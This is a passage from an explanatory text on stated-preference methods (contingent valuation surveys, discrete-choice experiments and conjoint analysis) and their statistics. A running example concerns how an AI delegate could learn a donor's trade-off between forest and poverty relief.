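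The median is the amount that half of households would pay, and it depends little on guesses about the few who would pay a great deal. But the total value to the public depends on the mean, which those few raise. Carson and colleagues later calculated a total of $4.87 billion using the lowest mean consistent with the votes, and $7.19 billion using a curve fitted to the same votes. So the choice of statistic could more than double the total from the same data.

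Carson, who led the study, writes that Alaska shared the results with Exxon and that the two sides settled for approximately $3 billion. Although that sum is close to the survey's estimate, it can't show that the survey measured people's values correctly, because a settlement reflects what each side expects from a trial. Also, only $1 billion of it was for damage to natural resources, and the other $2 billion or so was what Exxon spent on responding to the spill and restoring the area. Carson argues more convincingly that without a survey, the public's losses would have counted as zero, apart from the loss of recreation in the Sound, which another team had put at only $4 million.

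Exxon sponsored its own research, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency that had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, then asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) cautiously approved it in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluding that a well-conducted study could produce estimates "reliable enough to be the starting point" for a court's assessment of damages.

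The panel's conditions included random sampling, in-person interviews, a yes/no vote, a cautious design and checks that people had understood the questions. The Alaska study had already met most of them. The panel mainly added a test in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger version of the same good. Johnston and colleagues wrote their 2017 guidance partly because many people still judged studies by the 1993 list, which was out of date. For example, few researchers had followed the advice to interview in person, and a review of 17 studies found only minor differences between values from internet surveys and values from other kinds of survey. Johnston and colleagues are more wary of telephone surveys, because complicated programmes are hard to explain over the phone.

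### From votes to dollars: the Gulf oil spill

In 2010, BP's Deepwater Horizon well released about 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, the largest maritime spill in US history. A team of economists and survey specialists working for the government spent more than three years designing a study of the damage. Interviewers questioned 3,656 adults in person between October 2013 and July 2014, with a response rate of 48%.

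Respondents were told that another spill would happen within 15 years and that a proposed programme would prevent the harm completely. They then voted for or against the programme at a one-time tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435, chosen at random. To convince people that their votes mattered, the team had sent each household a letter from the Department of Commerce about the study's importance for policy.

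About half of the respondents heard about a smaller set of injuries: oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. The others heard about these injuries and about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The table shows the share of each group that voted for the programme, and the last two columns show a calculation for the larger set.

| Tax | Yes, smaller set | Yes, larger set | Step in tax | Larger-set share × step |
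|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% | $15 | $8.66 |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% | $50 | $24.40 |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% | $70 | $26.60 |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% | $130 | $44.98 |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% | $170 | $47.77 |
| Total | | | | about $152 |

The last column gives a minimum for the mean because it treats each household as willing to pay only the highest of the five taxes it would accept. A household that would pay $120 counts as $65, and one that would pay $1,000 counts as $435. At least 57.7% of households would pay each of the first 15 dollars, which adds $8.66 to the mean. At least 48.8% would pay each of the next 50, which adds $24.40, and so on up to $435.

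The team reported $153, with a standard error of $6.87. For the smaller set, the same calculation gives $132, while the team reported $136. The differences probably arise because the team weighted its sample to match the population. Multiplying $153 by the 112.6 million households the sample represented gives $17.2 billion. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for damage to natural resources. The details of the settlement are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

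The results passed the two basic tests of theoretical validity. In both groups, support fell each time the tax rose, and at all five tax levels it was 2 to 6 percentage points higher for the larger set of injuries. Researchers disagree about whether a rise in the mean from $136 to $153 is large enough for so much extra damage. Johnston and colleagues advise judging a study on all the evidence, including the quality of its design, because no single test can settle whether its values are valid.

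Calling the result a "minimum" also obscures how much it depends on the highest tax in the survey. The 28.1% who accepted $435 contribute $122 of the $152. If the survey had stopped at $265, the same votes would have produced a minimum of about $105. A higher top tax would presumably have raised the figure, since some of those people would have paid more.

None of these numbers would help Ana's delegate much. Although the mean was at least $153, more than half of respondents voted no at $65. In the Alaska study, the statistical model predicted median values from less than $1 to $421 for people with different characteristics. If Ana had taken part in the Gulf survey, her vote would have shown only whether her own value was above or below one of five prices.

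### What makes yes/no estimates reliable

Researchers can also fit a curve to the votes and calculate the mean from it. If the votes are informative, the choice of method should make little difference. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* by applying six methods of calculation to 120 data sets from 51 published studies. SBC stands for single binary choice, their term for the single yes/no question. By "reliable" they mean that the methods agree, not that people give the same answer when asked again.

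They started with a textbook example in which support falls from 91% at $5 to 2% at $50, with 100 people at each of ten prices. All six methods gave a value between $18 and $21. In real data, support rose when the price rose in 22% of the comparisons between prices. On average, 23% of people still said yes at the highest price, so the estimates depended on guesses about how much more those people would pay. One standard method gave a negative average value for about 18% of the data sets, which can happen when fewer than half of people say yes even at the lowest price.

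The curve-fitting methods generally gave more precise estimates when the sample was larger, when support fell steadily as the price rose and when few people accepted the highest price. Two common ways of calculating the margin of error tended to agree only when the sample reached about 1,100 to 1,900 people, depending on the method used for the mean. The average data set had 433 respondents. The Gulf study had about 1,800 for each set of injuries, well above the lower figure and just below the higher one. Whitehead and colleagues also consider support of 20% or more at the highest price a problem, and the Gulf study had 24% for one set and 28% for the other.

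The minimum calculation avoids guessing about the upper end, which makes its results look more precise, sometimes deceptively. Whitehead and colleagues estimate that they would look very precise even if support never fell as the price rose, which would mean that people had ignored the price. The Gulf study's standard error of $6.87 is a margin around the minimum, and the true mean could be much higher.

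The choice of method can also determine whether a study passes a test. Whitehead and colleagues ran 52 comparisons in which theory predicts that one group's value should be higher than another's, for example because it would avoid a greater health risk. The difference was statistically significant in 60% of them with the minimum calculation, but in only 37% with a widely used curve-fitting method. Whitehead and colleagues advise researchers not to rely on a single method.

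Larger samples would help a government agency but not Ana's delegate, which can only ask Ana. To narrow down her value, it has to ask her more than once, and a follow-up that raises or lowers the first price can raise the suspicions described earlier. Whitehead and colleagues see more promise in a series of yes/no questions in which the price doesn't depend on earlier answers and other features of the programme also change. In theory, people should answer honestly if they treat each question as separate. In one study Whitehead and colleagues cite, such a series showed that people would pay more for a larger amount of the good, which single votes had failed to detect.

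## Asking people to choose between packages: discrete-choice experiments

Unlike a vote on a single programme, a discrete-choice experiment can show how Ana weighs forest against poverty relief, because she chooses between packages that contain different amounts of both. An analyst uses her choices to estimate how much weight she gives each feature, and those weights give her delegate its exchange rate between the two.

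### Building the packages

The method suits goods that people see as a set of separate features. Johnston and colleagues warn that if people think of a landscape as a whole, splitting it into attributes may misrepresent what they value. Ana's fund is an easier case, because the hectares, the households and the cost can each vary independently.

MARBEFES's *Guidelines for the application of Stated Preference methods*, a manual from a European project on marine biodiversity, uses a 2020 study of the North Sea by Börger and colleagues as its example. Each package in that study had four attributes:

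- the share of the seabed restored to a natural condition (35%, 50% or 70%)
- the share of jobs in traditional coastal industries lost within ten years (10%, 25% or 50%)
- the share of seabird species with healthy populations (40%, 66% or 75%)
- a yearly household tax of up to £150.

The team took the attributes from earlier studies and an expert workshop, then tested them in focus groups in four English cities and in a pilot survey of 92 people.

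The levels have to be believable and far enough apart to influence people's choices. If almost everybody would pay the highest tax without thinking, cost will hardly affect the choices, and the analyst will learn little about it. The analyst also needs at least three levels of an attribute to tell whether its value rises in a straight line.

### Combining the levels

With six taxes above zero, the North Sea attributes allow 162 different packages and 13,041 pairs of packages. A full factorial design includes every package. A fractional design uses a subset, chosen so that the analyst can still separate the effects. Here is one for Ana, with two levels for each attribute:

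| Package | More forest | More households helped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hectares | 200 | $10 |
| 2 | 500 hectares | 600 | $40 |
| 3 | 2,000 hectares | 200 | $40 |
| 4 | 2,000 hectares | 600 | $10 |

Any two columns contain each combination of high and low exactly once, so no two attributes are correlated, and the design is called orthogonal. This design uses only four of the eight possible packages, but an analyst can't use it to tell whether two attributes are worth more together. Suppose Ana likes a package better when its forest and household levels match, both high or both low. Packages 1 and 4 match, and they are also the cheap ones, so an analyst would mistake this preference for a dislike of cost.

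Another problem is that Package 4 is at least as good as each of the others in every respect, so choosing it involves no trade-off. *Environmental Valuation with Discrete Choice Experiments* (Mariel, Hoyos and colleagues, 2021) notes that orthogonal designs often include packages that are plainly worse than their rivals. A predictable choice provides less information, because the information in a choice between two packages is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person picks the first. That product is 0.25 when both are equally likely and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance.

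Efficient designs use this fact by having a computer search for the set of cards that should give the most precise estimates. The usual measure of precision is the D-error, which combines the expected errors in all the weights, and the correlations between them, into one number. But p depends on the weights the study is meant to estimate, so researchers start from guesses based on earlier work or a pilot, and often average over a range of guesses. The North Sea team made an efficient design of 18 cards and split it into two blocks, so each person saw nine.

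An efficient card can also be hard to answer, because it offers a close choice between packages that differ in many ways. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence that people choose less consistently as designs become more efficient and more complex. Researchers can test a design by simulation before using it. They invent weights, generate thousands of sets of artificial answers from them, and check that the analysis recovers those weights.

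### "No change" and the number of cards

Most environmental surveys include a free "no change" option on every card. Without it, someone who wants neither package would have to pick one, and the analyst would conclude that she was willing to pay for it. The most common card has two packages and "no change". Cards with more packages may change how people choose. Mariel and colleagues describe a comparison in which people who saw four or five packages seemed more likely to treat a high cost as a sign of quality.

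MARBEFES recommends giving each person 9 to 12 cards, citing a study in which answers became more informative over the first 9 to 11 cards and then quickly less so. Mariel and colleagues think that researchers worry too much about fatigue. They cite one study that found no clear signs of it with 26 cards, and another in which people given 24 cards were not significantly more likely to drop out than people given fewer. The limit probably depends on how difficult the cards are and how much people care about the subject. Ana's delegate has only one person to learn from, so a longer sequence is worth trying, split into short sessions.

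### From choices to weights

Analysts explain the answers with the random utility model. Let F be the extra forest in thousands of hectares, H the extra households in hundreds and C the cost in dollars. The utility of a package is

U = V + ε,  where V = aF + bH + cC.

The weights a, b and c are called coefficients. The error ε covers everything else that affects the choice, such as a passing mood or a feature the analyst left out. People choose the package with the highest U. Because the analyst can't observe ε, the model gives only the probability of each choice.

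The economist Daniel McFadden linked this model to a simple formula. As Imbens and Wooldridge (2007) explain in their lecture notes, if the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the type I extreme value distribution, the probability of choosing package A from a card with A, B and "no change" is

P(A) = exp(V_A) ÷ [exp(V_A) + exp(V_B) + exp(V_0)],

where V_0 belongs to "no change". This is the logit model. The analyst looks for the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable.

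Suppose that Ana's coefficients are 0.40 per 1,000 hectares, 0.10 per 100 households and −0.02 per dollar. These numbers are invented, and they replace the dollar values in earlier examples. One of her cards might look like this:

| | Package A | Package B | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More forest | 2,000 hectares | 500 hectares | none |
| More households helped | 200 | 400 | none |
| Cost | $30 | $20 | $0 |
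| V | 0.80 + 0.20 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.20 + 0.40 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0 |
| exp(V) | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Probability | 40% | 33% | 27% |

The probability of A is 1.49 ÷ (1.49 + 1.22 + 1.00), or 40%.

The formula is known to handle similar packages poorly. If the card also offered an exact copy of A, A and its copy together would have a 57% chance of being chosen and B's chance would fall to 23%, although the copy adds nothing new. More flexible models relax the assumption behind this by allowing the errors of similar packages to be correlated.

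Ana's delegate could fit a basic logit itself. In *Can large language models assist choice modelling?* (2025), Sfeir, Nova and colleagues gave this task to twelve versions of AI models. OpenAI's o3 ran its own code and correctly estimated the formulas it had proposed. Getting informative answers from Ana is harder.

### Why the rate is a ratio

If Ana gains some forest and loses some households at the same cost, she is equally well off when a × (forest gained) = b × (households lost). The number of households she would give up for each unit of forest is therefore

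a ÷ b = 0.40 ÷ 0.10 = 4.

Her rate is 400 households per 1,000 hectares, since the units are hundreds of households and thousands of hectares. Dividing each benefit's coefficient by the cost coefficient, with the cost coefficient's sign reversed, gives its value in money. A thousand hectares are worth 0.40 ÷ 0.02 = $20 to her, and helping 100 households is worth 0.10 ÷ 0.02 = $5.

As with any utility score, the size of the coefficients means nothing in itself. Analysts get round this by fixing the variance of the errors, at about 1.64 in the logit model, and measuring the coefficients against it. A person who chooses consistently gets large coefficients, and a person who chooses erratically gets small ones. If λ stands for this unknown scale, the analyst estimates λa and λb instead of a and b, but

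λa ÷ λb = a ÷ b.

Doubling all of Ana's coefficients would raise her chance of choosing package A from 40% to 47% and leave her rate at 400.

All this assumes that a hectare adds the same value to a package whatever else is on the card. A rival model assumes that people try to avoid regret, so a package becomes less appealing whenever another one beats it on some attribute. Mariel and colleagues cite a review of 21 studies in which neither model consistently fitted better and the differences in fit were mostly small. If Ana did choose by regret, her rate would change with the alternatives, so the delegate could not use the same rate for every deal.

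### Uncertainty in a ratio

Each coefficient comes with a standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one set of answers to another. The delta method combines them. If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, the standard error of the rate is approximately

rate × √[(error of a ÷ a)² + (error of b ÷ b)²].

In the Krinsky–Robb simulation method, the analyst draws thousands of pairs of coefficients from the distribution implied by the estimates, calculates the rate for each pair, and drops the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results to get a 95% interval. The table gives these intervals for Ana's rate when the forest coefficient has a standard error of 0.05 and the household coefficient is estimated precisely or imprecisely.

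| Error of household coefficient | Delta method | Krinsky–Robb |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 275 to 525 | about 290 to 545 |
| 0.03 | 145 to 655 | about 230 to 990 |

The simulated interval is lopsided because the uncertain number is in the denominator. If the true household coefficient were 0.05 lower than the estimate, the rate would double to 800, but if it were 0.05 higher, the rate would fall only to 267. The problem gets worse when the denominator could be closer to zero. With a standard error of 0.05, some draws of the coefficient would be almost zero or even negative, and the rate could take almost any value.

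The delta method always gives a symmetric interval, so it misses this lopsidedness. Whitehead, in a correction to one of his own papers, calls his use of it a mistake for that reason. Gatta, Marcucci and Scaccia also found in simulations that the method often fails to reflect the lopsidedness. But Hole (2007), in *A comparison of approaches to estimating confidence intervals for willingness to pay*, found that the common methods gave similar results in most of his simulations, and that the delta method was the most accurate when the data were good. The first row of the table fits Hole's finding and the second fits that of Gatta and colleagues, so simulating the interval is safer.

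Money values are especially easy to distort because each one is calculated by dividing by the cost coefficient. If people hardly react to cost, that coefficient is close to zero and every dollar value comes out high. With a cost coefficient of −0.002, Ana's $20 would become $200. Her trade-off rate between forest and households doesn't depend on the cost coefficient, which is a good reason to estimate both from the same experiment instead of dividing one survey's dollar value by another's.

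### The average rate and one person's rate

A basic logit estimates one set of coefficients for the whole sample. Suppose half of the donors would give up 800 households for 1,000 hectares and the other half would give up only 200. The average is 500, which is no donor's actual rate. If Ana belongs to the first half, a delegate using 500 would trade away 1,000 hectares for 600 households and leave her worse off.

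Two kinds of model allow for such differences. A latent class model divides the population into a few groups, each with its own coefficients, and estimates the size of each group. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each group. A mixed logit model lets the coefficients vary continuously from person to person, and the analyst estimates their average and spread.

In a mixed logit, the analyst must also assume a shape for how preferences are spread across people, and this choice can strongly affect the results. With a normal (bell-shaped) distribution for the cost coefficient, some people would have a coefficient near zero or would even like paying more, and the average willingness to pay may not exist. Many analysts use a log-normal distribution, which keeps the sign the same for everyone, but the mean willingness to pay can then be far above the median. If the size of the cost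 coefficient has a median of 0.02 and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the median value of 1,000 hectares is still $20, but the mean is $33. With a standard deviation of 2, the mean is $148. Mariel and colleagues advise checking the whole distribution for implausible values. They also favour models that estimate the spread of willingness to pay directly. These models tend to give more believable values, although they fitted the choices less well in some early comparisons.

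Ana's answers alone would leave far too much uncertainty for an analyst to calculate a rate. Suppose she completes 24 cards without a "no change" option, each with two packages that differ by 1,500 hectares, 400 households and $30. With her invented coefficients, the standard errors would be roughly 0.30 for the forest coefficient of 0.40 and 0.11 for the household coefficient of 0.10. To reduce the household error to 0.03, she would have to answer about 340 cards. The North Sea study had about 10,900 answers from 1,212 people, or about nine per person.

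Analysts therefore start with the spread of coefficients in the population and give more weight to those that make a person's choices more likely. The donors whose rates are 800 and 200 have coefficients of 0.80 and 0.20 per 1,000 hectares, and both have a coefficient of 0.10 per 100 households. On a card that offers either 1,000 hectares or 500 households at the same cost, the first type would choose forest 57% of the time and the second type 43%. If Ana is the first type and answers 12 such cards, she will typically choose forest on seven. The analyst would then put the probability that she is the first type at 65% and estimate her rate at 587.

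Ana's true rate is 800, so the estimate is far too low. The 12 answers moved it only slightly from the group's average of 500. This pull towards the average reduces errors across a population, but it makes people with unusual values look more ordinary than they are. If Ana's rate were 2,000, this model could not estimate it above 800. Mariel and colleagues consider individual estimates meaningful only when each person has made many choices, and less precise when people saw different blocks of cards.

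Bigger differences between packages would help. A single choice of 5,000 hectares over 2,500 households would raise the probability that Ana is of the first type from 50% to 82%. But this assumes the five-thousandth hectare is worth as much to her as the first, which may be false. A delegate would probably do better to use the group's rate as a first guess, leave cost off the cards when it isn't part of the deal, and ask her about trades close to those it expects to negotiate.

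### When the choices mislead

People often simplify a card by ignoring part of it, which researchers call attribute non-attendance. Suppose three in ten respondents ignore the cost and the rest have a cost coefficient of −0.02. A logit fitted to everyone would give a coefficient of about −0.014, and 1,000 hectares would seem to be worth $29 instead of $20. Researchers look for this by asking people what they ignored, by fitting models in which some groups have coefficients of zero, or by tracking eye movements. According to Mariel and colleagues, what people report ignoring often differs from the models' estimates, and the models generally fit the choices better.

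If the number of households has no effect on Ana's choices, its coefficient will be near zero. She may not care about households, or she may have ignored them because three attributes were too many to consider at once. The delegate should ask her which is true before it gives up all the households for a small gain in forest.

Someone's answers are harder to interpret if she always picks the package with the most forest. She may refuse to trade forest for anything, or the other packages may never have offered enough. Her answers still set a lower limit on how much she values forest relative to households. If she prefers 500 hectares to 600 households at the same cost, her trade-off rate is at least 1,200 households per 1,000 hectares.

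Other people choose "no change" on every card. *Choosing not to choose* (Barreiro-Hurle, Espinosa-Goded and colleagues, 2018) defines the status quo effect as a systematic preference for the present situation that the attributes can't explain. Analysts measure it by adding a constant to the utility of "no change". A constant of 0.5 would raise the probability that Ana rejects both packages on her card from 27% to 38%. She would also need $25 worth of benefit from any change before accepting it.

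Whether a delegate should demand that $25 depends on where the constant comes from. Ana may like the present plan, distrust the people who would carry out a new one, or find the cards tiring. Barreiro-Hurle and colleagues' meta-analysis of environmental studies found a weaker status quo effect when the analysis allowed for differences between people, researchers excluded protest answers, or the choices were easier. At least some of the effect therefore seems to come from the survey rather than a real attachment to the present. The constant can also include a reaction to paying anything at all, because "no change" is usually the only free option.

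A package that is worse in every way is a useful check on attention, since anyone who picks it has probably misread the card or stopped trying. But such cards can distort the estimates. In the four-package design, package 4 costs the same as package 1 and provides more of everything, yet the logit model with Ana's coefficients gives her a 27% chance of choosing package 1. An attentive person would almost never choose it, so including many such pairs will make respondents look more consistent than they are when the choice is hard. It is better to use one or two as a test and leave them out of the estimation.

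People may be tired if, towards the end, they answer faster, choose less consistently or pick "no change" more often. Researchers can show the cards in a different order to each person and compare early answers with late ones. Early answers aren't always better, though, because people may still be learning what the attributes mean and what they want. Ana's delegate could repeat an early card near the end and ask her about any difference between her two answers.

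The last common mistake is to assume that value rises in a straight line with quantity. Analysts can check by estimating a separate coefficient for each level of an attribute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that they do this for Ana's forest and keep the household coefficient at 0.10 per 100:

| Extra forest in total | Utility | Rate for the latest hectares, in households per 1,000 hectares |
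|---|---|---|
| 500 hectares | 0.25 | 500 |
| 1,000 hectares | 0.40 | 300 |
| 2,000 hectares | 0.60 | 200 |
| 4,000 hectares | 0.75 | 75 |

Her average rate over the first 1,000 hectares is still 400, but a straight line fitted to all four levels gives about 220 households per 1,000 hectares across the whole range. A delegate that relied on this line would refuse to give up 300 households for the first 1,000 hectares, although Ana would give up as many as 400. It would also give up 400 households to go from 2,000 extra hectares to 4,000, an increase worth only 150 households to her.

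## Conjoint analysis and what its averages can and cannot say

The choice experiments just described are one form of conjoint analysis. Other forms use ratings or report averages that look like weights, and a delegate could easily mistake those averages for exchange rates.

The underlying theory dates from 1964, when R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed how to measure two features at once using only a ranking of their combinations. If the ranking passes certain consistency tests, each level of each feature can be given a number so that the sums of these numbers reproduce the ranking. One test is that the order of one feature's levels must not depend on the other feature. If Ana prefers 2,000 hectares to 500 when both packages help 200 households, she must also prefer 2,000 when both help 600.

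Market researchers took up conjoint analysis in the early 1970s, and a 1978 review by Paul Green and V. Srinivasan helped make it a standard tool. Political scientists adopted it widely only after *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) gave them a simple way to analyse the results. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 14,000 conjoint surveys a year.

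### Part-worths from ratings

Suppose Ana rates four packages from 0 to 10:

| | 200 households | 600 households | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hectares | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 hectares | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Average | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The part-worth of a level is the amount it adds to or takes from the overall average. Packages with 2,000 hectares average 6.5, compared with 5 overall, so that level has a part-worth of +1.5, and 500 hectares has −1.5. The two household levels have part-worths of +1 and −1. The predicted rating for the best package is therefore 5 + 1.5 + 1 = 7.5, and Ana gave it a 7.

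Part-worths give an exchange rate directly. The extra 1,500 hectares add 3 points, or 2 points per 1,000 hectares. The extra 400 households also add 2 points. So she values 1,000 hectares as much as 400 households.

A random utility model such as the logit infers the weights from choices. With ratings, the analyst treats Ana's number as the measurement and only has to take averages or, with more features, run an ordinary regression. Ratings also show how much she likes each package, not just which one she prefers. Four ratings gave a rough estimate of her rate, while a precise estimate from a logit would have required hundreds of choices.

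Ratings require an extra assumption, that a step from 2 to 4 on the scale means as much to her as a step from 5 to 7. There is some reason to doubt this, because the extra forest adds 4 points when the package helps 200 households but only 2 when it helps 600. She may care less about forest once many households are getting help, or she may just avoid the top of the scale. We can't tell which from four ratings. Asking people to choose between packages avoids this problem and is closer to the decisions they make outside surveys, which is probably why it has become the most common form of conjoint analysis.

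### The average marginal component effect

Political scientists often want to vary many features at once. In 2012 Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 people to choose between imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight features, including age, religion and income. There were 186,624 possible candidates, and the respondents judged 3,466, too few to compare each possible candidate with every other.

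The solution was to draw every feature at random. Apart from chance, candidates with military service then differ from those without it only in that respect, so the analyst can compare how often people chose each group. The result is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one feature moves from a baseline level to another and everything else about the profile and its rival stays fixed. The average is taken over all respondents and all combinations of the other features.

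Here is an invented data set in which a group of donors made 400 choices between two random packages, so that they saw 800 packages in all:

| Package | Times shown | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hectares, 600 households | 200 | 175 |
| 2,000 hectares, 200 households | 200 | 125 |
| 500 hectares, 600 households | 200 | 75 |
| 500 hectares, 200 households | 200 | 25 |

The donors chose 75% of the packages with more forest (300 of 400) and 25% of those with less (100 of 400), so the AMCE of more forest is 50 percentage points. For households, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, which gives an AMCE of 25 points. These shares are called marginal means, and some researchers prefer to report them instead of AMCEs. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which 14,239 people compared packages of AI regulation, reports marginal means in its main results.

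This calculation requires that earlier cards don't affect later answers and that it doesn't matter which package appears on the left. It doesn't require a theory of how people decide, because the AMCE correctly describes the average effect on their choices whether they weigh everything up or follow a rule of thumb. This is an advantage over the logit, but it comes from trying to estimate less.

### When most people prefer the opposite

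Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik objected that an AMCE can point one way while most people prefer the other. Imai (2020), in *Discussion*, reproduces their example, in which five voters rank four candidates:

| Rank | Voters 1, 2 and 3 | Voters 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Male Republican | Female Democrat |
| 2 | Female Republican | Female Republican |
| 3 | Male Democrat | Male Democrat |
| 4 | Female Democrat | Male Republican |

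Three of the five voters prefer the man to the woman in both parties. If every candidate runs against each of the other three, with five votes in each contest, the male Republican gets 9 of 15 votes, the female Republican 10, the male Democrat 5 and the female Democrat 6. Women get 16 of 30 votes and men 14, so the AMCE of being a woman is 2/30, or about 7 percentage points in women's favour.

The first three voters care most about party and use a candidate's sex only to break ties. Over the six contests, each gives men two more votes than women. The last two voters care most about the candidate's sex, and each gives women four more votes than men. Because the AMCE mixes the direction of a preference with its intensity, the two voters with strong preferences about sex outweigh the three with weak ones.

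Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto replied that the AMCE was always meant to describe a candidate's average share of the vote. In the example, women get a larger share against randomly drawn opponents, even though the man wins three of the four contests between a man and a woman. Bansak and his colleagues have a good case for counting intensity when the aim is to predict votes. Most donors to Ana's fund might prefer a programme with a green logo, but if the logo never changes anyone's vote, its effect should be close to zero.

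Imai concludes that both sides have the mathematics right and disagree only about which quantity is useful, and that this depends on the application. He also warns that the AMCE depends on which rivals a candidate faces. If the five voters chose only between candidates from the same party, as in a primary, men would beat women by three votes to two every time, and the AMCE would favour men. Hainmueller and colleagues had suggested making every combination of features equally likely unless there is a strong reason not to, but Imai wants researchers to justify that choice too.

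Schwarz and Coppock (2022) reanalysed candidate-choice experiments from around the world and found that being a woman raises a candidate's support by about 2 percentage points on average. This average is good evidence that voters' preferences aren't what keeps women out of office, but it doesn't show that most voters prefer women.

A feature can also matter to respondents and still have an AMCE of zero, because its effects can cancel out in the average. If donors want a charity to run small programmes and a government agency to run large ones, the average effect of having a charity in charge could be zero even though every donor cares who is in charge. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) therefore proposes a test of whether a feature matters in any way, given the other features.

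### The Moral Machine

The largest conjoint experiment on moral trade-offs is the Moral Machine, a website on which people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes failed. Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each session had 13 scenarios, and the groups at risk differed in features such as size, age, sex, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Some choices were between people and pets, or between passengers and pedestrians.

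The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The AMCE for age was 49 percentage points. Countries fell into three broad groups, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group, which includes many Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern group, which includes much of Latin America.

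Programming these numbers into a car would be a mistake. The users were volunteers, mostly young, educated men, so the sample doesn't represent their countries, even though it is huge. They also had to pick one group to save, with no option to treat both equally. When Bigman and Gray (2020) let people say that a car should treat both groups equally, most of them chose that for features such as sex and social status. A forced choice can make a faint preference or a reluctant guess look like support for discrimination.

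Even a perfect sample would not have given the car an exchange rate between lives, because an AMCE of 49 points for age doesn't measure how many old people's lives are worth one child's. The experiment would have had to offer that trade repeatedly with different numbers of people, but most of its scenarios about age put equal numbers on both sides, and most of those about numbers added people to an otherwise identical group. An average of people's choices also can't determine whether a public policy should weigh lives by age at all.

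Random scenarios do at least make the AMCEs credible. *MoCa* (2023), which compares the moral judgements of people and language models, had to use stories from published experiments. It argues that the features of these stories are close to random because the stories come from many papers. That is a much weaker guarantee than random assignment, since the original researchers wrote each story to make a particular point.

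### Random error in the answers

Clayton and colleagues reran eight published political conjoint studies with new respondents. The new AMCEs closely matched the old ones, with a median correlation of 0.9. But when they repeated each person's first card after the fifth, with the two profiles swapped left to right, only 77% of people on average chose the same profile, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing the repetition.

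To correct for this, they assume that each answer has the same probability e of being the opposite of what the person really prefers. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − e)² + e².

Agreement of 75% implies that about 15% of answers are wrong. Such errors pull the AMCE towards zero, because some people who prefer a profile reject it and the reverse. The corrected figure is

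corrected AMCE = observed AMCE ÷ (1 − 2e).

At 75% agreement, an observed AMCE of 20 points becomes about 28.

The correction matters most when researchers compare groups. Suppose the measured effect is 20 points among older people, who give the same answer to a repeated question 90% of the time, and 18 points among younger people, who do so 70% of the time. The corrected effects are about 22 and 28 points, so the younger group responds more strongly. In the eight studies, the correction reversed about 5% of the differences between groups. One original study had reported that Republicans were more opposed than Democrats to admitting migrants who worked as house cleaners, but after correction Democrats were more opposed.

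The correction doesn't change an exchange rate, because it multiplies every effect by the same number and leaves their ratios alone. Ana's delegate also can't use it to tell which of her answers were mistakes. Some may not have been, because a person who is almost indifferent between two packages could sensibly pick either. The logit model predicts that people will change their answers most often when the choice is close. Clayton and colleagues found little sign of this pattern in realistic surveys, which suggests that much of the disagreement is carelessness or confusion. But their formula would also count a change of mind as an error.

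### A test against real votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters received a leaflet that described each applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration. The ballots are an unusually good benchmark because researchers know what information the voters had. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave the same kinds of description to 1,979 citizens of those municipalities in 2014 and compared the results with the ballots.

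In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education lowered the chance of rejection by only about 3 points. The researchers tried five survey designs, some with a paragraph about each applicant and some with a table. The most accurate design showed two applicants side by side in a table, although the real leaflets had described one applicant at a time in words. Its estimates were within 2 points of the real effects on average.

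This is impressive, since the votes and the survey were more than ten years apart and people might have hidden their prejudice from a researcher. The average error makes the method look slightly better than it is, because several features, such as age and sex, had almost no effect in the real votes, and even a survey that measured preferences poorly could get those right. The voters also didn't have to give anything up. So the test supports using conjoint surveys to predict how a group will vote on packages like these, but it provides little evidence about what people would pay or whether the survey could predict one voter's decisions.

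### Which results give an exchange rate

The invented data on 400 choices fit two very different groups of donors. In the first, everyone has Ana's rate of 400 households per 1,000 hectares. In the second, donors would not give up any forest for any number of households, and they consider households only to break ties. If neither group makes mistakes, both make the same choices, because at Ana's rate the extra 1,500 hectares are worth 600 households and the cards never offer more than 400 in exchange.

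A delegate that treated the AMCEs of 50 and 25 points as weights would calculate a rate of about 533 households per 1,000 hectares. That is too high for the first group, and the second group has no rate. The ratio of two AMCEs is close to an exchange rate only under special conditions, such as when people have similar preferences and each feature shifts their choices only slightly.

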